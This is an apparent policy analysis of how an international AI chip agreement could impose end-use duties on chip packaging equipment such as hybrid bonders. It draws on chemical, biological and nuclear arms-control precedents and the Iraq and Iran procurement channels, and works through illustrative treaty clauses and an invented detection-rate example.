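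The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on chemicals states that its schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They only determine which chemicals are subject to the treaty's detailed rules. The OPCW also inspects some large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, partly because these plants could switch to making weapons.

Two lesser-known provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention are closer to the problem of packaging tools. A state that exports a Schedule 3 chemical to a non-member must obtain a certificate from the recipient government that names the end users and the end use and promises not to pass the chemical on. The treaty also classifies production equipment partly by how it has been used, so an ordinary reactor vessel becomes part of a chemical weapons production facility if someone uses it for the final stage of making a nerve agent.

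### Novichok

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent. The Soviet Union had developed these agents during the Cold War, but none of them was in the CWC's schedules. The CWC still prohibited using one as a weapon, or making or keeping one for that purpose. But because the agents were unlisted, a laboratory that held them for legitimate research did not have to follow the declaration and inspection rules for Schedule 1.

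The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a change to Schedule 1(A) on October 16, 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Under the CWC's simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes, a change passes without a vote of the full membership if the OPCW's Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. Russia objected, so the proposal went to the annual conference of all members. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position after other states accepted Russia's proposal to add further chemicals.

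The conference adopted both proposals on November 27, 2019. Chemistry World reported that they added five families of compounds, the first additions since the treaty took effect. The changes applied from June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Alastair Hay, a toxicologist who attended the conference, said the OPCW "can now keep tabs on these chemicals" (The Wire).

Under the general-purpose criterion, the ban covered Novichok agents even before they were added to the schedules in June 2020, so the delay in listing them affected only monitoring. If the ban had depended on the schedules, a state could have stockpiled the agents legally until then, and Russia could have delayed their listing.

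The treaty's record has the same gap between the ban and the monitoring. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. It had much less success with what members did not declare, as the attacks in Syria show. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, whether or not a listed chemical is there, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

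### A purpose test without inspectors

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention has no list of banned agents, and no organisation inspects members for compliance. A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused member may have a veto.

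The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then breached it by running the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the programme until 1992.

Members spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies at risk. Chipmakers could raise the same objection about secrecy to inspections of a packaging line, because their bonding recipes are trade secrets.

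### "Especially designed or prepared"

Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars members from supplying any country without nuclear weapons with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The article therefore allows the sale of a centrifuge only if inspectors can follow the uranium that goes through it.

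The treaty does not define the phrase, so an exporter could read it narrowly. A group of supplier countries, the Zangger Committee, therefore began meeting in 1971 and published an agreed list in 1974. It became known as a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the safeguards requirement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, published its own list in 1978. That list now specifies even the wall thickness and diameter of centrifuge rotor tubes.

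Controlling parts "especially designed" for enrichment gave exporters a workable rule, but it left out the machines that make those parts. A machine that forms rotor tubes, for example, can also make aircraft components. Before 1991, Iraq bought many machine tools of this kind for its secret weapons programme, and in 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a second list for dual-use items. The words "specially designed" in entry 3B991 cause much the same difficulty for hybrid bonders.

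### What the supplier groups promise about unlisted goods

Since 2004, the dual-use guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) have included a catch-all, under which member governments should require authorisation to export an unlisted item if it is or may be intended, even in part, for a "nuclear explosive activity". China joined the NSG that year, so it has accepted the principle that a government can control an unlisted machine because of its use.

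The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include Russia but not China, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including some chipmaking equipment. Its 2003 statement on unlisted dual-use items, reprinted in its *Best Practice Documents* (2018), requires authorisation when officials tell an exporter that goods for an embargoed country may serve a military end use. An exporter that already knows of such a use must report it. Each government chooses its own definition of "military end use", but the suggested definition is use with an item on that government's military list.

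The statement covers a wider range of arms embargoes than the similar EU regulation. It includes regional embargoes to which a government has "voluntarily consented to adhere", which seems to fit the EU's 1989 political declaration on China. But its suggested definition of military end use, like the EU's, does not cover a bonder used to make commercial AI memory. The statement leaves governments free to restrict exports for other reasons of public policy, so a member could add advanced chips to its own catch-all without asking the others.

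A second statement, from 2007, covers end-use checks before, during and after licensing. It calls end-use certificates essential but "not a substitute for a full assessment of risk". It leaves each government to judge how sensitive a sale is, and that judgement does not bind the others. The Netherlands can therefore consider the sale of a bonder risky while South Korea considers it routine, even though both belong to the arrangement.

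Neither group's commitments are legally binding. The WTO describes Wassenaar's decisions as "politically binding", and members make them by consensus. A member that ignores them faces no sanction beyond the other members' displeasure.

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, shortly after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which had sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution binds every UN member because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It bars states from helping non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to control exports of related materials, including by "establishing end-user controls".

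The resolution therefore comes closest to a worldwide legal duty to check who receives dual-use goods. But it defines "related materials" as equipment, materials and technology that treaties, supplier arrangements or national lists already cover and that could help make these weapons or their delivery systems. An unlisted bonder falls outside that definition. A Security Council committee reviews national reports and arranges assistance, but it does not inspect companies or approve exports, and governments decide for themselves which controls are appropriate.

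| Agreement | Purpose test | What it lists | Who checks | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any toxic chemical without a permitted purpose | Chemicals for declaration and inspection | OPCW | Yes, on members |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Any agent or toxin without a peaceful justification | Nothing | No inspectorate | Yes, on members |
| NPT, Article III.2 | Equipment made for producing or using fissionable material | Nothing itself; supplier groups wrote the lists | IAEA, for the nuclear material | Yes, but the supplier lists are not |
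| NSG guidelines | Unlisted items for nuclear explosives | Nuclear and dual-use items | Each government | No |
| Wassenaar statement, 2003 | Unlisted items for military use in embargoed countries | Nothing itself; it supplements Wassenaar's lists | Each government | No |
| Resolution 1540 | Weapons for non-state groups | Nothing itself; it refers to existing lists | Each government; a UN committee reviews reports | Yes, on all UN members |

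### Iraq: a list that decided what to examine

The Security Council has twice gone further and made individual sales depend on the buyer's declared use. The Council banned almost all trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. From 1996, Iraq could sell oil and spend the money on civilian goods under UN supervision. Any member of the Council's sanctions committee could put a contract on hold if it suspected a military use, unless the goods were on a pre-approved list.

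According to the GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the committee was holding up goods worth $5.1 billion by April 2002, and the United States had placed about 90 percent of the holds. The goods included $34 million worth of water trucks, held pending more information on their weight and composition.

In May 2002 the Council replaced this system with the Goods Review List, a long list of dual-use items, and kept the ban on military goods. Under the procedures published by the UN (2002), a seller's government sent each application to a UN office, and weapons experts from the IAEA and a UN inspection commission had ten working days to look for listed items. If they found none, or did not respond, the sale could go ahead.

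A dual-use item on the list went to the sanctions committee. The seller's government could request an assessment of the risk that Iraq would divert the item and the humanitarian effect of refusing it. The committee could approve the item, approve it with conditions, refuse it or ask for more information. If the committee did not respond, the item again counted as approved. The British minister Mike O'Brien told Parliament that the list "is not a denial list" (Hansard (2002)).

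The UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003) gives the results for the first six months.

| Applications, July to December 2002 | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fully processed by the UN office | 4,563 | $8.55 billion |
| Found to contain listed items | 193 | $599 million |
| Of those, fully processed by the committee | 74 | $102 million |
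| Denied | 45 | $27 million |
| Rejected | 8 | $21 million |

At most 21 of the 74 applications can have succeeded, though together they made up about half of the value. Despite what the minister said, the list was therefore close to a denial list for many of the goods on it. But it let through nearly everything else. When the experts reassessed 1,860 applications that had been on hold, they found that 969 included no listed goods. Governments acting on suspicion alone had blocked many goods that they were willing to allow once they had to agree on what worried them.

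A shorter queue could also improve the checks on use. The UN's *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraphs 7 and 8* (2002) predicted that monitors would be able to track each sensitive item more thoroughly if they had fewer to track, and recommended approving listed goods with end-use verification where necessary.

The system covered only goods that went through it. According to the GAO, UN contractors at the border physically inspected about 7 to 10 percent of approved deliveries and had no authority to stop anything else. The GAO estimated that between 1997 and 2001 Iraq earned $6.6 billion from smuggling and illegal charges, money it could spend as it liked. Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the sanctions and earlier inspections had probably worked better than the GAO feared. Little of that success can be attributed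 to the Goods Review List, because it had been in use for less than nine months.

### Iran: approval with the buyer's government at the table

Iran's procurement channel came out of the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The deal was a political commitment, but the UN Security Council endorsed it in *Resolution 2231 (2015)* and made approval through the channel a binding condition of certain sales. In return, the resolution provided for earlier UN sanctions to end once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken agreed steps.

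*Annex IV*, the deal's procurement section, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), applied the channel to everything on the NSG's trigger list and to items intended for civilian use on its dual-use list. It also covered "any further items" that the exporting state thought could contribute to activities inconsistent with the deal. So in principle, a government could have applied to export an ordinary machine.

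The seller's government submitted a proposal with the declared use, its location and a certificate signed by an Iranian authority. A working group of China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Iran then had up to 30 working days to decide. One objection stopped a proposal unless two members referred it to a higher body, which decided by consensus. If nobody objected, the group recommended approval to the Security Council.

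If an item would make or repair another product, anyone completing the form in the EEAS's *Optional End-Use Certification* had to describe that product, its purpose and its end user. A packaging company completing such a form for a bonder would have to describe the memory stack and the company that would put it beside a processor.

Iran had to give the IAEA access to the places where trigger-list items would be used. For dual-use items, Iran had to let the exporting state verify the end use, with help from outside experts if that state asked. German inspectors, for example, would have been responsible for checking a machine tool exported from Germany.

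Sellers made little use of the channel. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* found that about two thirds of the first 16 proposals came from Germany. They covered machine tools, carbon fibre, capacitors and other goods. In a report to the UN Security Council (2017), the working group counted ten proposals over about half a year. It had recommended five for approval, one had been withdrawn and four were pending.

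The next available half-yearly count, a year later, was 13 proposals, according to a report to the UN Security Council (2018). That report and the Security Council report that followed it cover 18 proposals: 12 recommended for approval, one for disapproval, four withdrawn and one still pending.

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which gave companies good reason to avoid Iran even with UN approval. By May 2025 the working group had met 99 times but had no proposals under review in the preceding six months, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025). That September the earlier UN sanctions returned through a procedure in Resolution 2231, over Russian and Chinese objections.

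These numbers show that rival governments can agree on sales of dual-use machines one by one. They don't show whether the machines stayed in their declared use, and the group's work was confidential. The Washington Institute also pointed to a weakness in cases of suspected smuggling, where the country that made an item reported whether it met the specifications for review and no outside body checked the answer.

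### How far the precedents carry over to packaging tools

A purpose test can work even when an item has a large lawful market. The CWC has allowed the trade in phosgene, which is used to make plastics, to continue for almost three decades. But hardly any plastics company wants to make poison gas, and every member of the treaty has renounced it. By contrast, stacking HBM for AI processors is among the most profitable uses of a bonder, and companies advertise it to investors. A purpose test for bonders would have to separate this work from other commercial work in the same industry, and China's government wants its companies to do both.

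Nuclear and chemical inspectors can also look for physical traces. The UN Security Council's *Fifteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2023) describes how the IAEA questioned Iran about uranium particles at its Fordow plant enriched to 83.7 percent, far above the declared level. The IAEA eventually had no further questions about Iran's explanation. With a bonder, the only traces of use are recipes and production records, which its owner controls.

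An interruption in monitoring would be serious because an owner can switch a bonder to different work without moving it. An inspector returning after six months might never learn what the machine had been used to stack in the meantime. After Iran cut back the IAEA's access in 2021, the agency concluded that even full cooperation would not let it "re-establish continuity of knowledge", and that it would need a new baseline.

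The CWC's condition on types and quantities is more useful. Quantity helps a little, since a company with modest orders for phone memory should not need a hundred precise bonders. Type may help more, because a company that says it packages camera sensors would find it hard to explain why it needs a bond head made for tall stacks of very thin memory dies, even if the bonder it fits is ordinary.

The number of applications is a practical obstacle. The Iranian channel handled about a dozen proposals in a busy half-year. The Iraqi system coped with thousands because only about 4 percent of applications contained a listed item. The UN also cleared 5,888 types of goods in advance, so applications containing only those goods needed no expert review. China's chip industry buys far more equipment than either system dealt with, and a body that examined the declared use of every packaging tool would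 soon have a backlog like the one in Iraq before 2002. An end-use rule on this scale would probably need its own list to separate goods that need review, such as bonders, from those that don't, such as moulding resin, even if the list did not decide what was forbidden.

Iraq also had no choice about its system, because the Security Council imposed it after a war. China is a permanent member of the Council and can veto any such resolution. The Iranian arrangement is the more realistic precedent, since Iran accepted checks on its imports in exchange for relief from sanctions. But that arrangement also depended on the United States keeping its side of the bargain, which it did for less than three years after the deal took effect in January 2016.

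## How an end-use obligation could work in an agreement on AI chips

When the United States restricts the sale of a bonder to a Chinese packaging house, it does so without China's agreement. The Chinese government can limit what buyers tell their suppliers, and a packaging house that puts the bonder to a new use breaks only a foreign law. If China joined a treaty with the same restriction, it would have to enforce the restriction against the packaging house, and inspectors could get regular access to the bonder.

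A treaty would remove the two biggest practical weaknesses of the US end-use rule, lack of access and lack of cooperation. The duty could fall on the machine's owner, who knows what the machine is used for, rather than mainly on the seller, who has to guess. If the owner later changed the use, its own government could punish the owner.

A treaty could also forbid something easier to recognise than the US rule does. The US rule is meant to keep China from making advanced chips at all, so it has to distinguish stacking AI memory (HBM) from other commercial work. An agreement China was willing to sign would probably let it make AI chips on lines that inspectors monitor, and forbid production anywhere else. A company could then stack HBM openly and would have less reason to lie about how it uses its bonders.

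But a bonder on a camera-sensor line could still stack memory, and a government could sign the treaty and run a secret line. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues explain that a state can fairly easily show inspectors what a declared site does, but has great difficulty proving that it has no undeclared sites. A promise about use also does little about a state that plans to withdraw, because the state keeps the bonders on its monitored lines after the inspectors leave.

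### What published proposals say about tools

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty to prevent the development of AI substantially smarter than humans. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest AI training runs and require owners to keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared, monitored facility.

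Under Article VI of the draft, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of chip production, from the fabrication of HBM and logic chips through testing, packaging and assembly. AI chip production would stop at any plant where monitoring was not in place. The article has no equivalent of the American back-end exclusion, so inspectors would watch packaging too.

The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips. Sales of AI chips among members would have a presumption of approval. Transfers of AI chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, who would consider whether the recipient might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues reason that AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas a country that built its own supply chain and then withdrew could keep producing chips for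 many years.

The draft leaves a large gap on end use. It defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as equipment "used to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips" and leaves a more complete list to a future annex. It does not say whether a machine must already be in such use, or whether the buyer's intention or the machine's capability is enough. If only current use counts, a bonder for a camera-sensor factory would be non-AI equipment, which members could trade with one another freely.

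If the sensor factory later switched to AI processors, the bonder would become AI equipment without any transfer for the Council to approve. Articles II to VIII do not require the owner to report the change, the buyer to provide an end-use statement, or a toolmaker that learns of the new use to report it. They do cover the reverse case, in which a monitored plant stops working on AI chips, the technical body oversees the conversion, and the monitoring ends.

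The technical body would also monitor plants "potentially producing" AI chips. Read broadly, that phrase would cover any packaging house with a suitable bonder, but inspectors would then also visit a great many makers of ordinary electronics.

It is also unclear how the draft treats high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The draft defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI computations, and HBM only stores data. Article VI lists HBM fabrication among the steps to monitor, so the draft is meant to cover HBM somewhere. But a bonder that only stacks memory does not obviously "package AI chips", and its owner could argue that the controls on equipment transfers don't apply.

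The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's report has even less about tools. Harack and colleagues suggest tracking specialised equipment such as EUV machines to find every relevant chip factory. They call this kind of verification important for many agreements but refer readers to other publications for details. Their section on transferring development resources covers AI chips, remote computing and training for professionals, but not manufacturing tools. They do discuss one relevant obstacle, which is that leading chipmakers and their governments would resist mutual inspection of production if it exposed trade secrets.

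Other proposals focus on chips and wafer factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements and their verification. Six include tracking chip production, three include inspecting chip factories, and only two include export controls on factory equipment. One of those two, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), proposes an international body to coordinate declarations and inspections for companies that make chip tools and components.

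Koopmanschap and Barten are not very worried about secret factories, because a plant that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly today. This is less reassuring for packaging, because a bonding line is much smaller than a wafer factory, although it still needs a supply of memory dies and processors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of factories necessary for AI chip production at fewer than 20, but that figure covers fabrication and excludes separate packaging houses.

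Both arguments depend on a concentrated industry. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that tracking new chips would become substantially harder if the supply chain spread out, and that this would be difficult to reverse. Packaging tools already come from many more suppliers than EUV machines do.

The closest parallel to a supplier's end-use duty concerns software. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that the three main suppliers of chip-design programs could work with inspectors to limit use to legitimate organisations doing permitted research. A software company can refuse to renew a licence if a customer breaks the rules. A bonder maker has less control after delivery because it can usually withhold only parts and service.

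### A duty based only on purpose

An agreement could let its members, called Parties, make AI chips only on production lines that they declare and inspectors monitor. Its drafters could write the duty on packaging tools in at least three ways. In the illustrative clauses below, the Technical Body is the treaty's expert staff, and the Council is its governing group of states. The two clauses that forbid undeclared production name high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as AI chips, so that they clearly cover both.

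A purpose-only clause could read:

> (1) No Party shall use any equipment to produce AI chips or high-bandwidth memory on an undeclared line, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to use or supply equipment for that purpose. (2) Production includes stacking, bonding and packaging, in any building. (3) If it is unclear whether a use is forbidden, the Technical Body decides, and the owner shall not use the equipment for the disputed work until it does. (4) This obligation applies to every new use of the equipment and binds every new owner. An owner or supplier that learns of a forbidden use shall report it within ten days.

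This clause is attractive because it covers every tool, including hybrid bonders that no control list covers and machines that nobody has invented yet. It follows the general-purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A camera-sensor maker can buy, move and resell its bonders without asking anyone, and governments don't have to negotiate a technical annex.

But nobody has to declare where the bonders are, and an owner running a secret line is unlikely to report it. The Technical Body would therefore depend on suppliers, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to tell it where to inspect.

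Checking a buyer's stated purpose from a distance also gives only weak evidence. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate comparing a buyer's declared use of exported AI chips with its known line of business as low in effectiveness. The comparison would probably work even less well for bonders, because stacking HBM and stacking phone memory are the same line of business.

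### A duty based only on a list

A list-only clause would regulate the machine and ignore what it makes:

An agreement could prohibit each Party from transferring equipment listed in Annex A, or allowing anyone to operate it, without the Council's approval. Each approval would name the owner and the production line. For this obligation, production would include stacking, bonding and packaging, and Annex A would describe equipment for these steps by its technical characteristics. The Technical Body would decide whether a model is listed and could inspect listed equipment on its approved line. A new owner or line would require new approval, but a new use on the same line would not.

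An inspector can apply this clause by checking whether the bonder with a given serial number is on its approved line, without judging anyone's intentions. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a similar system, in which plants account for their most advanced chipmaking machines, monitors watch procurement, and inspectors look for undeclared machines.

The clause also deals with withdrawal better than a promise about use can, because the Council could refuse to approve more bonders than a country needed for its declared production. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) favoured countrywide US export controls on all equipment capable of advanced production. The same reasoning applies to the clause, since a rule about capability works even if nobody knows what the owner intends.

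The objection is that the rule covers only the machines its annex describes. If Annex A described thermocompression bonders but missed hybrid bonders, a company could use hybrid bonders to stack memory without breaking the agreement. A broader annex would cover them but would also require Council approval for thousands of harmless machines.

Correcting the definition of chipmaking equipment could also be slow. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could make urgent changes, effective for thirty days, to limits on training, chip clusters and research, but not to this definition. Either the United States or China could veto an update, and each would have a reason to do so if its own companies made the new machine.

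### A ban based on purpose, with a list for reporting

The drafters could also forbid undeclared production whatever the equipment, and use a list only to decide which machines owners must report:

> 1. No Party shall produce AI chips or high-bandwidth memory, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so, except on a declared and monitored line. This applies whatever equipment the line uses.
> 2. Production includes stacking, bonding and packaging.
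> 3. Each Party shall report all equipment listed in Annex B on its territory, wherever and whenever it was made, with its owner, line and use. The Technical Body may inspect this equipment. Annex B does not limit paragraph 1.
> 4. An owner shall report a new use, line or owner 30 days before the change.
> 5. The Technical Body shall decide doubtful cases within 30 days, and the disputed work shall stop until it decides. If the Council blocks a decision, the work may resume under monitoring.

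If Annex B misses a type of bonder, the inspectors lose information about it, but using it on a secret HBM production line is still a breach. The sensor maker must file a report but does not need to wait for permission.

The reporting duty also makes it less important to prove what a company intended. If inspectors find a listed bonder in a building that no report mentions, the missing report is itself a violation, even if they never learn what the bonder stacked. A company that switches a reported bonder to stacking HBM without notice also violates the duty, although that would be harder to detect.

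Paragraph 5 provides for monitoring during a deadlock because the United States and China would probably insist on a veto, which Scher and colleagues' draft gives them. If a veto ended the matter, a government could block a finding against its own packaging house. If a veto kept the line closed, a rival could shut down lawful work by refusing to agree. Monitoring costs the owner much less than closure, and neither government gains much by prolonging the deadlock.

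The main objection is that reporting does not limit capacity. A country could declare every bonder, obey the rules for five years, and then withdraw with an industry it did not have before. The drafters could add a ceiling, as Scher and colleagues do by letting the Council cap annual AI chip production, but a cap on chips would not remove spare machines. Reports and inspections would also be expensive, and chipmakers would worry about revealing their bonding recipes.

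### What a site check would have to do

Both clauses with a list depend on inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says physical inspection can be deployed now but takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective for checking whether AI chips are where they should be. That rating concerns only location, and a bonder's operator can break the rules without moving it from its approved place.

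Inspectors can also be fooled about where equipment is. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly shipped servers to China illegally and replaced them for an inspection with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial numbers. A treaty inspector should therefore have the owner run the bonder rather than rely on the serial number on its case.

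To check use, inspectors could count what goes in and out of a line, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. For example, if a declared HBM line received 1,000,000 memory dies and shipped 100,000 stacks of eight, the stacks would account for 800,000 dies, and the owner would have to explain the other 200,000. Many may be scrap, which the owner would have to keep for inspection. If the owner couldn't show inspectors all the missing dies, some might have gone to a secret line. These counts would miss a secret line with its own supply of dies, so inspectors would need to count at the memory factory too.

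### An example with 100 bonders

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the designs interact and are not estimates of real detection rates.

Suppose exporters ship 100 bonders to a country that has joined the agreement, and 10 of them end up on an undeclared line. If sellers learn a bonder's true use 30 percent of the time and always report it, a duty based only on purpose would uncover 3 of the 10 on average. If site checks prompted by a list find half, they would uncover 5.

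If sellers and inspectors find bonders independently, both miss a given bonder 0.7 × 0.5 = 35 percent of the time. Under the combined duty, they therefore find 65 percent of the bonders, or 6.5 on average. The total is less than 8 because they sometimes find the same machine.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Purpose only | List only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 3 | 5 | 6.5 |
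| Sellers learn the true use 10 percent of the time | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Site checks find 20 percent | 3 | 2 | 4.4 |
| The list misses 4 of the 10 bonders | 3 | 3 | 5.1 |
| 5 of the 10 stay on approved lines and secretly change use | 3 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Inspectors also find every bonder that sellers find | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The row on secret changes of use is based on the assumption that inspectors notice only machines that have moved. If they also had any ability to detect a new use, the combined figure would be higher.

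The last row shows how much the result depends on whether sellers' reports and inspections are independent. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise say that combining methods of finding hidden data centres helps if the methods are independent. Sellers and inspectors may both catch careless owners and miss careful ones, in which case the sellers' reports add nothing. The two sources are more likely to complement each other if sellers notice unusual orders for parts while inspectors look for missing machines.

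Averages can also mislead if all 10 bonders are on one line, because the machines probably share an owner and a cover story. If sellers either see through the story completely or believe it completely, they find all 10 bonders 30 percent of the time and none 70 percent of the time. With a separate 30 percent chance for each machine, the average would also be 3, but sellers would have a 97 percent chance of noticing at least one, which could lead inspectors to the rest. If site checks also succeed or fail for the whole line, the combined duty misses everything 35 percent of the time.

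False alarms would also burden the honest owners of the other 90 bonders. If inspectors wrongly suspect 5 percent of those machines, they raise 4.5 false alarms on average, almost as many as the 5 real cases they find. This is a reason to give the Technical Body a quick way to settle doubtful cases.

### Tools made at home

Suppose a domestic toolmaker also supplies 10 bonders to undeclared lines in the same country. An export rule doesn't cover them, because they never cross a border. If the agreement covers only exports, 6.5 machines are still found under the combined duty, but out of 20, so the detection rate falls from 65 percent to about 33 percent even though the inspectors are working just as well.

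An agreement can do better than an export control by requiring reports on domestic machines, as paragraph 3 of the combined clause does. But a domestic toolmaker may be unwilling to expose a project its own government supports. Suppose it learns and reports the true use only 5 percent of the time, while site checks still find it half the time.

| 20 undeclared bonders, half of them domestic | Purpose only | List only | Combined |
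|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement covers only exports | 3 | 5 | 6.5 |
| The agreement also covers domestic tools | 3.5 | 10 | 11.75 |

Most of the improvement comes from the site checks, and it is optimistic to assume that they work as well for domestic machines as for imported ones. For imported bonders, inspectors can compare a country's reports with the sales records of Besi, Hanmi or ASMPT. If the companies delivered 100 machines and the country reports 92, inspectors can look for the other 8. This comparison is less reliable for domestic bonders because the government being inspected may control both the reports and the sales records.

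Harack and colleagues raise the same problem for chips. Knowing the total supply limits how much a state can hide, but secret production makes the total misleading. Inspectors could get a partial check by monitoring domestic toolmakers' factories and counting the imported parts they use, such as precision stages and cameras. As Chinese toolmakers replace those parts with their own, the check will become less useful, and an agreement that starts later will begin with a less reliable count.
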